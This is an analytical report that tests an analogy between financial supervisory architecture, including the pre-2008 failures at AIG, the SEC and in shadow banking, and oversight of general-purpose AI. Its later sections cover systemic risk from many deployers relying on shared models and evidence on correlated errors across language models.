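# Lessons from financial regulatory architecture for overseeing general-purpose AI

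## Ways of dividing financial supervision, and the argument about AI drawn from them

Supervisory architecture is the way a country divides responsibility for overseeing an industry among public bodies. In finance, many countries have separate authorities for banks, insurers and securities firms. Others have a single authority for the whole industry, and a few have one body that checks whether firms are sound and another that protects their customers. After the 2008 financial crisis, many critics concluded that supervisors who each watched one sector had let a danger to the whole system grow in the gaps between their responsibilities. Some writers on AI policy expect the same problem with general-purpose AI models, because one company's model can end up in products across medicine, banking and education, which each have their own regulators.

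### What financial supervisors do

*Central banks and financial oversight* (Restoy, 2018), a speech by the then chairman of the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, names two traditional jobs of financial supervisors. Prudential supervision aims to keep a firm solvent and able to pay what it owes. Supervisors set how much capital a bank must hold against losses, examine its books and press its managers to change course when they dislike what they find. Conduct supervision concerns how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Its typical tools are advertising restrictions, rules on conflicts of interest, bans on insider trading, and suitability standards, which prohibit selling a risky product to someone who cannot afford the loss.

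The crisis added macroprudential oversight, which covers risks to the financial system as a whole. A bank can look sound on its own and still be dangerous because many other banks hold the same assets or borrow from it. Systemic risk is the risk that distress spreads or strikes many firms at once and harms the wider economy. Restoy counts a fourth job, resolution, which means dealing with a failing bank before it harms others.

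These jobs can conflict. The Group of Thirty's *The structure of Financial Supervision* (2008), a study of 17 jurisdictions by a private body of senior central bankers and financiers, gives the example of a bank running short of cash. Its prudential supervisor may want to keep this quiet while the bank works out its problems, since publicity could start a run. Investors want to know at once, and a conduct supervisor has a duty to make sure they are told. Much of the debate over architecture is about who should settle such conflicts, and where.

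### One firm under four models

Countries use four models of financial supervision, and the model determines who supervises a company with a banking licence that takes deposits, sells life insurance and deals in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as an interest rate or a currency). The Group of Thirty cautions that there may be no pure example of any of the four.

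The sectoral model has one authority for each sector. In its older version, which many writers call the institutional model, a firm's legal form determines its supervisor. The bank supervisor therefore oversees a bank's deposits, insurance policies and derivatives, for both soundness and conduct. A rival with an insurance licence can sell an identical policy under a different supervisor and different capital rules. In a looser version, regulators' responsibilities follow the sectors in which a firm operates. Godwin's *'Twin Peaks' financial regulation* illustrates this with a bank that sells life insurance and may answer to both the banking regulator and the insurance regulator.

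If the company now moves each business into a subsidiary with its own licence, each supervisor oversees one part of the group. The Group of Thirty found that, in Mexico in 2008, no supervisor took the lead on financial groups or looked at a group's accounts as a whole.

Under the functional model, authority follows the activity, whatever kind of firm carries it out. The banking supervisor oversees the company's deposits, the insurance supervisor its policies, and a securities or derivatives regulator its trading desk. The model's main attraction is that the company and its rival now face the same rules for the same policy. The drawback is that someone has to decide how to classify each activity. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have argued for years over whether particular products are securities or futures, and the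 Group of Thirty blames those disputes for delaying new products and driving some business abroad. It also identifies a more serious defect, which is that no functional regulator has enough information about all of a firm's activities to monitor systemic risk.

A single regulator supervises all sectors for both safety and conduct. Our company would have one supervisor overseeing all three businesses, and no boundary disputes. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known example until Britain abandoned the model after the crisis. The old divisions tend to return as departments within the agency. Germany's single regulator, BaFin, largely organised itself by sector, and the Group of Thirty doubted that a derivatives expert in one department would consult insurance experts in another any more readily than if they worked for separate agencies. There is also no second agency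 to catch a problem that the single regulator overlooks.

Twin peaks divides supervision by objective. Two authorities supervise our company, and each looks at all three businesses. The prudential authority checks whether the company could still pay its depositors, policyholders and trading partners after a bad year. The conduct authority checks whether the sales staff told customers the truth about the policies. Australia has used this model since the late 1990s, and the Netherlands also uses it, with its central bank as the prudential authority. When soundness and fair treatment conflict, the two authorities have to argue over what to do, whereas a single regulator can quietly sacrifice one objective for the other.

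The United States fits none of the four models. The Group of Thirty called its system functional with institutional parts, and counted five federal agencies supervising banks and similar lenders alone. State agencies also supervise these lenders, and insurance is left almost entirely to the states. Critics of divided oversight usually have this system in mind, so some of what they say about "the sectoral model" is really about the United States and its unusually large number of agencies.

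Under any of the four models, a country can give the macroprudential work to its central bank or to a committee of agency heads, or leave it unassigned.

### How many countries use each model

The standard count comes from *Financial supervisory architecture* (Calvo, Crisanto, Hohl and colleagues, 2018), a survey of 82 jurisdictions for the Financial Stability Institute. The survey could not classify three of them (Cyprus, the Kyrgyz Republic and Timor-Leste). Of the other 79, half used the sectoral model, and about 30% had a single regulator, according to slides by Pascual Gutiérrez, who co-wrote the survey. The remaining fifth were "partially integrated", which includes twin peaks as well as countries such as France and Italy, where one agency covers banks and insurers and another covers securities. Only eight jurisdictions had twin peaks. The survey has no separate category for the functional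 model, so it does not show how common that model is.

Eleven of the 79 jurisdictions surveyed had changed their supervisory model since 2007. Seven of those had moved from the sectoral model to a more integrated one. The survey found no clear convergence on a preferred model and suggests that no single formula may suit every country.

Jurisdictions that the crisis hit directly were about five times as likely to change model as the rest. Pascual Gutiérrez reports that seven of these 19 did so, which leaves four among the sixty or so others. The difference suggests that governments in the affected jurisdictions thought their old model had contributed to the failure. It is weak evidence that they were right, since a government under pressure after a crisis has reasons to reorganise whether or not reorganising helps. Far more countries kept their model and added to it. In the survey, 86% said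 they had set up a macroprudential authority, in most cases the central bank.

No later worldwide count seems to have appeared. *Developing a Resilient Securities Market Supervisory Architecture* (2026) looks newer and covers more jurisdictions (101), but its data describe March 2016. It puts single regulators at 30.7%, almost exactly the survey's figure, and twin peaks at about 7%. It counts far fewer countries under the traditional models, with nearly 25% institutional and under 12% functional, probably more because it uses the Group of Thirty's definitions than because of any real change. Godwin's claim that almost 80% of OECD countries have changed their architecture since 1998 covers a longer period and a richer set of countries. The safest conclusion is that reorganisation was common both before and after the crisis, and that the sectoral model remained in use through both periods.

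### The argument about AI, in four premises

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into products in many sectors. The developer is the company that builds the model. The deployer is whoever uses it in a product or service, such as a hospital with a note-taking assistant or a bank with a chatbot for complaints. The hospital and the bank may well use the same model. A developer that sells its own chatbot to the public is also a deployer. The distinction matters because an authority is allowed to supervise only the firms or activities within its regulatory perimeter. The hospital is within a health regulator's perimeter and the bank is within a bank supervisor's, but the developer may be outside both.

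The case for learning from finance runs like this:

1. In finance, divided oversight missed systemic risk.
2. General-purpose AI carries risks of a similar shape.
3. Governments have divided AI oversight in the same way, and the divided bodies are missing those risks.
4. A different architecture would do better.

Each step of the argument could be false while the others are true, though people who make the argument often don't separate them. Premise 1 is a claim about causes. Showing that oversight was divided and that a crisis followed is not enough to establish it, since Britain had a single regulator and also had a crisis.

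Premise 2 depends on what "shape" means. The relevant similarity is that trouble at one supplier could reach everyone who depends on it, and many users of one model could make the same mistake on the same day. According to Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, have already named AI as a possible new channel for systemic risk within finance. Whether AI used outside finance can produce anything like a financial crisis is a separate and harder question.

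The evidence for the second of Premise 3's two claims is mixed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that financial regulators produced a disproportionate share of the enforceable provisions in guidance and other soft law, with just four financial-sector documents containing 15 of the 55 it counted. Sector regulators can therefore set enforceable rules for AI, but these rules tend to apply under the same conditions as the older rules they grew from. A duty to report fraud, for example, does not apply when a model fails in some other way.

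Premise 4 is a comparison, so it needs evidence about the alternatives. Someone could accept all the argument's claims about 2008 and AI and still doubt that a merged agency, or a pair of agencies, would have noticed more.

### The analogy at its fullest

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, is probably the fullest recent statement of the analogy. It covers the platform economy as well as general-purpose AI. It draws on eighteen case studies, according to *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026), a notice from LSE, Paech's university. Some of the cases come from the 2008 crisis and the rest from the rise of digital finance since.

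From these Paech and Cohen take six challenges that financial regulators met and digital regulators now face:

- Supervisors know less than the firms they supervise.
- Systemic risk is hard to recognise.
- Rules have to keep up with a changing industry.
- The timing of intervention matters, since firms and markets settle into habits that are hard to undo later.
- Regulation has to be effective in practice.
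- Authorities in different countries have to coordinate.

They find substantial structural parallels, but also find that the digital case is worse because the technology changes faster, algorithms are opaque, and the same business model runs across many sectors.

Paech's summary says that before 2008 a "shadow banking" sector of about $60 trillion did the work of banks almost entirely out of supervisors' sight. When short-term funding froze, losses spread to money-market funds that held trillions more. He concludes that governments must build visibility in advance, through reporting duties and disclosure standards. He also contrasts the improvised handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, for which American authorities had procedures ready. This contrast fits poorly with premise 4, because between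 the two episodes the United States added a council and a consumer bureau but kept most of its agencies, so any improvement came largely from preparation and new powers.

The paper's conclusion, that governing the digital economy well will take resources on the scale of the post-crisis reforms, is also more about commitment than architecture. The paper is therefore a strong source for the claims about finance and about likeness (premises 1 and 2), but a weaker one for the claim that redrawing the lines between agencies would help. Paech comes closest to an architectural view when he says that rules should treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever the firm calls them, which is the principle behind the functional model.

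He also cautions that his analogy is imperfect. After 2008, financial supervisors could at least agree on stability as their aim. Digital regulation has "no such common star", because its technical disputes reflect real political conflicts over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. He advises binding countries to cooperate where their interests align and accepting lasting differences elsewhere.

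The contrast may be a little too sharp. The Group of Thirty listed four goals for financial regulation, and the twin-peaks model exists because two of them conflict. Still, the designers of twin peaks could name those two objectives and give each its own agency. Anyone who wants to copy the design for AI first has to identify the objectives to be divided between agencies.

### Three ways oversight fails

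"The regulators missed it" can mean different things, and they call for different cures.

*Missing authority* means that nobody has the power to act. In 2008, hedge funds and private equity firms had a large role in financial markets but mostly had no direct supervisor. The parallel in AI is a developer that no sector regulator has authority over. Reorganizing the existing agencies doesn't fix this unless a legislature also extends a regulator's powers.

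*Divided information* means that each supervisor has only part of the evidence, and the danger shows only when someone combines the parts. If a hospital regulator hears of one odd fault and a bank supervisor of another, neither may learn that both came from the same model. The argument from finance is most persuasive for failures of this kind, because merging agencies, or making them share what they know, addresses the cause directly. Even so, a council or a common reporting system might fix the problem more cheaply than a merger.

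*Unused authority* means that a body has both the power and the information to act but does not. It may lack staff or nerve, or it may have come to share the industry's view of the risk. Real cases usually involve other failures too. The FSA had full authority over Northern Rock, the British mortgage lender that suffered a run in 2007. The FSA's own review found that responsibility for the bank had passed between three heads of department in three years, that heavy workloads may have strained staff, and that information was poorly shared inside the agency. Part of that failure was therefore divided information within a single agency. Where authority simply goes unused, a new architecture helps only if the new body has more staff, a clearer duty or stronger political backing than the old one.

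## What divided oversight missed before 2008

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that divided oversight missed systemic risk, comes from the United States, where the crisis began and oversight was unusually divided. It consists of particular failures, each of which can involve missing authority, divided information, unused authority or a mix of these.

### Who supervised what in 2007

GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state ones. These were the main bodies:

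| Body | What it oversaw |
|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Nearly 1,700 national banks |
| Federal Reserve | Companies that own banks, and nearly 900 state-chartered banks |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Over 5,200 other state-chartered banks, and deposit insurance |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | About 820 thrifts (savings institutions), and the companies that own them |
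| National Credit Union Administration | Over 5,000 federal credit unions |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities dealers, exchanges, mutual funds and investment advisers |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Futures trading |
| Two housing finance agencies | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (one agency), and the Federal Home Loan Banks (the other) |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection at lenders with no other federal supervisor |
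| State agencies | Insurance (up to 55 authorities), state-chartered banks, mortgage brokers, some securities work |
| Self-regulatory organizations | Day-to-day rules for securities and futures firms |

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to combine under one parent company. Each business kept its own "functional" regulator, and if the group included a bank or thrift, another agency supervised the parent.

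GAO found that no agency was responsible for assessing risk across the whole financial system. Supervisors sometimes examined several large firms on the same subject, such as stress testing, but they did not consistently use the results to look for risks to the wider system (Hillman, *Financial Regulation*, GAO testimony to the Senate, 2009).

### What AIG sold

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organisation, with over $1 trillion in assets and customers in more than 130 countries. Much of its trouble came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which held about a tenth of the group's assets.

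AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a bond or other debt defaults. Many buyers wanted cover on collateralised debt obligations, securities made by pooling other debts. Most of the debts in these pools came from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with limited or poor credit. Each pool has layers, and losses fall on the bottom layer first. AIG covered the top layer, which ranked above even the AAA-rated one, so it would owe compensation only after losses had wiped out every layer below.

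This looked very safe, and AIG treated it that way. The parent company guaranteed everything Financial Products owed, so the subsidiary could trade on AIG's AAA rating. AIG put up no collateral when it sold the swaps, set aside no capital against losses and did not hedge. But the contracts let buyers demand cash as security later, and those demands grew as the mortgages went bad and AIG's credit rating came under pressure. AIG could therefore run out of cash before it owed any compensation for a default.

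Financial Products stopped selling this cover in December 2005 because it saw mortgage lending standards slipping. By then it had $80 billion of obligations and commitments, according to *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), testimony by a regional director of the OTS. In the summer of 2008 buyers demanded tens of billions of dollars in cash. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September, and the next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress set up to watch over the bailouts, reported in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010) that total government assistance reached $182 billion.

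### What the state insurance regulators could see

State regulators, led by New York and Pennsylvania, supervised AIG's American insurance companies. They could inspect those companies' books, but a 2000 federal law barred them from regulating the swaps.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis, thought it decisive that AIG's swaps were not regulated as insurance. In its conclusions on AIG, which Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reprints in full, it argued that insurance law would have made AIG hold adequate reserves and stopped it from promising collateral or selling protection to speculators. On the swaps, then, the state regulators' problem was that they lacked authority.

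The insurers' regulators did have authority over AIG's other large drain on cash, its securities lending programme. AIG's insurers lent out securities and took cash in return, which AIG had to repay or renew every two weeks on average. Lenders typically put that cash into safe, short-term assets such as Treasury bills, but AIG's insurers put much of it into mortgage-backed securities, which took far longer to pay out and then fell sharply in value. At its peak the programme held $90 billion. Finn says that the insurers' regulators had approved the lending agreements. As an OTS official he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the size of the programme supports his point that the swaps were only part of the problem.

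Two parts of AIG had bet on the same mortgages under different supervisors, and both needed cash in the same weeks. This is the best example of divided information in the case. State regulators had no responsibility for the swaps, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) relied on them for information about the insurers. The law let the OTS question an insurer directly only in certain circumstances, such as to assess a material risk to the thrift or its parent.

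Still, these supervisors could share information. The OTS had cooperation agreements with all but two of the state insurance regulators, and from 2006 it held annual meetings where state and foreign supervisors could question AIG and then talk among themselves. The OTS was also the only agency responsible for supervising the whole group.

### What the OTS could do, and what it did

The OTS supervised AIG's parent company because the group had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets, roughly a thousandth of the group's total. The Commission described this arrangement as regulatory arbitrage and said AIG had chosen a weak regulator.

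Sources disagree about how much power the OTS had over AIG. According to Finn, Congress had written the law to protect thrifts from their parent companies, and had never asked the OTS to protect the parents or the wider economy. Financial Products did no business with AIG's savings bank, so on this reading the OTS had little ground for intervening. But Finn also says that the OTS could examine the parent and its subsidiaries, and that it rated the whole group on its capital, its concentrations of risk and its risk management. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the OTS had "the power and the duty" to spot AIG's risks and make the company reduce them. The panel's reading is more convincing, because an agency would have little reason to rate a trillion-dollar group's capital if it could do nothing about a bad rating.

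Finn's testimony gives the sequence of events:

- In 2004 the OTS began targeted reviews of AIG's businesses, including Financial Products, which sold most of its swaps between 2003 and 2005.
- In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses at Financial Products in stress testing, accounting policy and the management of credit risk. Financial Products had stopped selling the mortgage swaps three months earlier.
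- In early 2007 it recommended that AIG revisit the assumptions in its models. Until June of that year the models still showed losses as a remote possibility.
- In June 2007 it took formal enforcement action against the savings bank, over its mortgage lending, and required AIG to set up a $128 million reserve to help the affected borrowers.
- In March 2008 it downgraded its rating of the whole group.

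In a March 2008 letter, the Office of Thrift Supervision told AIG that oversight of its Financial Products unit lacked "independence, transparency, and granularity", according to Claims Journal's report on a congressional hearing, *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008).

The OTS examined the right subsidiary and found real faults there, but Finn describes no order to hold more capital or cash against the swaps. The only formal enforcement action he describes concerned the savings bank. The agency's acting director, Scott Polakoff, later told a Senate committee that the OTS bore some responsibility and had not fully assessed how vulnerable AIG's swaps were, according to Consumer Watchdog's *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*.

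The OTS also lacked insurance expertise. GAO found that in March 2007 it had one insurance specialist, although it supervised several groups whose main business was insurance. An OTS official replied that functional regulation spared agencies from developing expertise in every field. The division of labour thus gave the OTS, as umbrella supervisor, a reason not to learn the business of the largest group it supervised. This does not excuse its failure on the swaps, because Financial Products had no functional regulator for the OTS to rely on.

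Oversight of AIG therefore failed mainly because regulators did not use the authority they had and lacked authority over the swaps as a product. Information also failed to reach the Federal Reserve, the only agency able to lend AIG as much as it needed. Federal Reserve officials later told GAO that they became acutely aware of AIG's condition only in September 2008, six months after the OTS downgrade.

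The Congressional Oversight Panel thought it unlikely that a better-designed system would have prevented the disaster, since AIG's own managers did not understand the risks they had taken. That may be too pessimistic. More than two years passed between the last of these swaps and the collapse, and a determined supervisor could have used the time to make AIG raise capital and build up cash. But this would have depended more on the supervisor's determination than on a new regulatory structure. Congress later abolished the OTS, and according to *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report to Congress, AIG then went more than two years without a consolidated banking regulator for its non-insurance business.

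### Derivatives after the 2000 law

AIG's swaps were unregulated because Congress had chosen to exempt such contracts. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 left most over-the-counter derivatives (those traded privately rather than on an exchange) outside federal regulation and barred states from regulating them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis".

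Credit default swaps then grew from a little over $6 trillion in 2004 to nearly $58 trillion three years later, according to GAO, which used figures from the Bank for International Settlements. By then, all over-the-counter derivatives totaled about $596 trillion. These are notional values, the amounts that contracts refer to, and they greatly exceed what anyone stood to lose. Dealers' record-keeping had not kept up with the growth. In 2005 they were still processing credit default swaps on paper, and the New York Fed began pressing them to clear a large backlog of unconfirmed trades.

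Congress had deliberately withheld this authority, despite GAO's recommendation in the 1990s to bring the largest derivatives dealers under the same kind of oversight as other major firms. A different regulatory architecture would not have helped, because the same law would have bound a single regulator too.

Information was also divided among agencies, so none could work out who owed what to whom in the derivatives market. Bank supervisors could examine derivatives dealing inside banks, but investment banks dealt mostly through affiliates that the SEC did not directly oversee. A month before Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

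Some of the Commission's members thought the majority had exaggerated this. In a dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, three of them (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011) argue that derivatives other than credit derivatives played no meaningful part in the crisis. If they are right, about nine-tenths of the $596 trillion is irrelevant.

A fourth member, Peter Wallison, dissented separately. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) quotes him as saying that the Commission never found evidence that credit default swaps had contributed significantly to the crisis by linking firms together, and that AIG was the only company known to have failed because of them. He is right about the record, but the government paid AIG's trading partners in full, so nobody found out which of them would have failed without the rescue.

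### The SEC's voluntary programme

Until 2008 the five largest American investment banks were Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC oversaw the subsidiaries that dealt in securities, but no law gave anyone the power to supervise the parent companies, where the firms managed their overall risks. This became a problem when the European Union changed its rules in 2005, because the banks expected to need a group-wide supervisor to keep operating in Europe.

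The SEC responded in 2004 with a voluntary programme. A participating bank let the SEC examine its parent company and affiliates and monitor their capital. In return, the bank could use alternative capital rules.

GAO reports that at the end of 2007 the five investment banks held between $26 and $34 of assets for every dollar of capital. The five largest commercial banking groups averaged about $13. At 34 to 1, a 3% fall in asset values wipes out the capital. Larger banks bought Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, Lehman went bankrupt, and the other two became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, suspended the agency's programme for supervising them and conceded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

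GAO and the Commission disagree about whether the SEC had the power to act. GAO says the SEC could not compel a bank to fix anything, because its only sanction was to expel the bank from the programme. The Commission says the SEC could have required more capital and halted risky practices, but did not.

Each explanation is partly right. Expulsion was a serious threat to a bank that needed the programme for its European business, but expelling a bank would have ended the SEC's own view of the parent company. That makes a supervisor reluctant to act, and it is reasonable to call this missing authority. There is also evidence that the SEC would not have used stronger powers even if it had them. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed, Cox was still expressing "comfort about the capital cushions" at the big investment banks. Divided information has little to do with this case, because the SEC could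 examine each firm as a whole.

### Shadow banking

Paech describes shadow banking as bank-like business that supervisors could hardly see. This description fits some parts of shadow banking better than others, as two of the parts closest to the mortgage crisis show.

Divided oversight partly missed mortgage lending by companies that were not banks. Subprime loans grew from about 9% of new mortgages in 2003 to 24% in 2006. GAO found that 21 of the 25 largest lenders of subprime and similar loans in 2006 were not banks. The 25 lenders made over 90% of such loans by value, and the 21 made 81% of the group's loans, worth $441 billion. Federal consumer protection laws applied to these 21 lenders, but federal agencies did not routinely examine them as they did banks. In 2004, GAO had recommended that Congress give the Federal Reserve a greater role in monitoring lenders that belonged to the banking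 groups it supervised. The Fed began a pilot programme only after the subprime crisis had started.

Regulators also failed to use authority they had, and the clearest American case involved the loans at the root of the crisis. Under a 1994 law, the Fed could ban unfair or deceptive practices in the mortgage market. It banned some in 2001 and did not act again until 2008. A Fed official told Congress in 2007 that such rules are hard to write because whether a practice is unfair depends so much on the facts of the individual case. The Commission nevertheless called the Fed's inaction the prime example of ignored warnings and said that the Fed was the one body with the power to set prudent lending standards.

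Divided oversight did cause delay in this case. In late 2005 the five federal agencies that supervised banks, thrifts and credit unions started work on joint guidance about loans with low initial payments that later rose sharply. They finished one set of standards in September 2006 and another, for subprime loans, in June 2007, after many subprime lenders had gone out of business. The agencies had the power and information they needed, but the five of them took much longer to agree than a single agency would have needed to decide.

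The other part was separate legal entities that banks created to hold assets off their balance sheets, which let the banks hold less capital. Many of these entities bought mortgage securities and other long-term assets with short-term borrowing. When lenders stopped renewing the loans in 2007, the banks had to take many of the assets back. One large bank had more than $1 trillion in such entities.

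These entities were opaque, but the banks that backed them were among the most closely supervised firms in the country. A government working group observed in March 2008 that supervisors had not insisted on proper disclosure of what the banks might owe. The accounting and capital rules of the time required little, so supervisors lacked some authority, but they could have asked more questions than they did.

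### The same crisis under other supervisors

None of this shows that divided oversight caused the crisis, and Hennessey and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it did. Large financial firms also failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland and Spain, under different supervisors and, in many cases, stricter rules. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too. An explanation that relies heavily on features unique to American regulation cannot account for these cases.

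The three dissenters look instead for causes that the United States and Europe shared. They emphasise the savings that flowed out of China, other large developing countries and oil exporters, which made borrowing cheap in both places. They cite an estimate by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that differences in these flows explain about 31% of the variation in house-price growth across countries from 2001 to 2006. That is a large share for one factor, but it leaves most of the variation to be explained by others, which could include poor supervision.

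Hillman's testimony supports the same conclusion. It compares Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain, which all had fewer supervisors with broader responsibilities than the United States. The crisis affected all five, and GAO concluded that no one approach was necessarily more effective at preventing or softening a crisis. The testimony attributes Australia's milder experience to relatively strict standards, and Canada's to banks that were less willing to take risks. But five countries is a small sample, and GAO chose them by judgement.

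These comparisons are weakened by the links between the foreign failures and the American ones. Some foreign banks relied on contracts with AIG to meet their own capital requirements, the Congressional Oversight Panel notes, and many had bought American mortgage securities. Bad oversight in the United States could therefore harm banks abroad. The dissenters have a partial answer, since some of the firms that failed abroad had not bet solely on American housing. Their argument shows that a country could have a crisis without divided oversight, but not that divided oversight made no difference in the United States. The dissenters themselves blame AIG's failure partly on ineffective regulation and supervision.

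In *After the big bang and before the next?*, Masciandaro and Quintyn (2009) deny that supervisory architecture was among the root causes of the crisis, but say that weak oversight, regulatory gaps and poor exchange of information are often related to that architecture. Both claims fit the American cases.

### The part of premise 1 that survives

Before 2008, no American supervisor was responsible for adding up the risks that different firms were taking, so officials failed to notice that a great many firms had made the same bet. According to the Commission, they thought risk had been diversified when it had become concentrated. This supports a narrower version of premise 1 than the one people usually argue from.

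The dissenters' explanation of the crisis supports this claim, although they don't draw the connection. Two of their ten essential causes are that firms built up highly correlated housing risks and that unconnected firms then failed together because of them. Thomas told the House Financial Services Committee that the crisis was at its core a panic set off by losses from such risks. Macroprudential oversight is meant to catch shared losses of this kind.

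Divided oversight also did smaller, better-documented harm. It slowed the mortgage guidance and let firms choose a supervisor, as AIG did and as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it changed regulators. It sometimes led agencies to obstruct each other. Before the thrift Superior Bank failed, the OTS refused to let the FDIC join at least one examination, even though the FDIC insured the bank's deposits.

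The Fed's inaction on mortgages and the OTS's on AIG were largely failures to use existing powers, and Congress chose to leave derivatives alone, so divided oversight was not the main reason regulators failed. The Commission's majority, which was harsher on regulators than the dissenters were, wrote that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it".

GAO thought it unclear whether more attention to system-wide risk would have fully prevented the crisis, but reasonable to think that someone would have seen the breadth of the problem sooner. Congress later gave the task of monitoring system-wide risk to a new council of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council.

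## Whether the risks of general-purpose AI resemble systemic financial risk

Premise 2 is that general-purpose AI carries risks similar to those that built up in finance before 2008. The comparison is plausible for two of the four ways financial trouble becomes systemic, much weaker for a third, and true of the fourth only within finance.

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, list five sources of systemic risk. Firms hold the same assets (common exposures), have claims on each other (interconnectedness), rely on a few firms that nobody can quickly replace (lack of substitutability), borrow short-term to buy long-term assets (liquidity mismatch), and borrow a lot (leverage). The last two do much of their damage through runs, when creditors rush to get their money out,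 and fire sales, when firms sell assets in a hurry and drive down prices for other holders. Combining these two leaves four channels to compare with AI: common exposure, contagion through contracts, runs and fire sales, and dependence on a few critical firms.

### Common exposure: ten sectors and one model

Of the sources of systemic financial risk, common exposure has the closest counterpart in AI. Deployers that use the same model are exposed to the same flaws, much as banks that held the same mortgage securities were exposed to the same losses. Researchers call this reliance on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture."

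Suppose ten sectors each rely on a model with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If each sector has its own model and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten use one model, and it can fail only through a single flaw that affects every sector, the chance is 1%. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which the sectors have separate models but a fault common to all of them accounts for a tenth of each sector's risk.

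| | Ten independent models | Separate models, some shared risk | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given sector's model fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one sector fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% | 1% |

A regulator that watches one sector sees only the first row. Even with perfect records, it would expect one failure a century in all three cases. Adding up the ten regulators' averages would not help, because the expected total is also the same in all three cases. Because the information is divided among the regulators, someone would have to compare the dates and causes of failures across sectors to tell the cases apart, or know in advance which sectors use which model.

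The mixed case, in which only some failures share a cause, is probably the most realistic, and the reassuringly low estimate does not hold there. If a shared fault causes just a tenth of the failures, a collapse of all ten sectors is 10¹⁷ times as likely as it would be if the sectors failed independently.

The example assumes that failure is all or nothing, that every sector is equally likely to fail, that a shared flaw hits everyone in the same year and that nobody has a fallback. In practice, deployers adapt the models they buy, and a flaw in calculating drug doses may never matter to a bank. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more uniform. Sharing training data reliably did, but sharing an underlying model gave mixed results that depended on how each user had adapted it.

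The case against a shared model also assumes that harm grows faster than the number of failures. If ten failures at once are exactly ten times as bad as one, the average harm is the same in every column, and the shared model has far fewer bad years. In finance, harm usually does grow faster, since a healthy bank can buy one failed rival but not ten. The same could well be true of AI, for example if hospitals and banks all needed the same engineers in the same week, but there has been no such episode to measure.

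### How often different models make the same mistake

Deployers that buy from different developers may still get models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

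Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, better models will fail less often but will share more of their remaining failures.

Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Garg, with the earlier study, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is. The excess agreement mostly shrank, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

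Jo and colleagues then showed that the same method can hide real similarity. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, which very likely have much in common, the correlation again disappeared, and it came back as they added other companies' models. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard. They could not tell which explanation was right for the Helm data.

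This dispute matters less for systemic risk than for the choice of remedy. If every model fails on the same hard case, a hospital and a bank that use different models still fail together, whatever the statistical cause. The cause matters for the remedy because switching developers doesn't help with questions that every model gets wrong. It also matters when comparing models with people, because people struggle with hard cases too.

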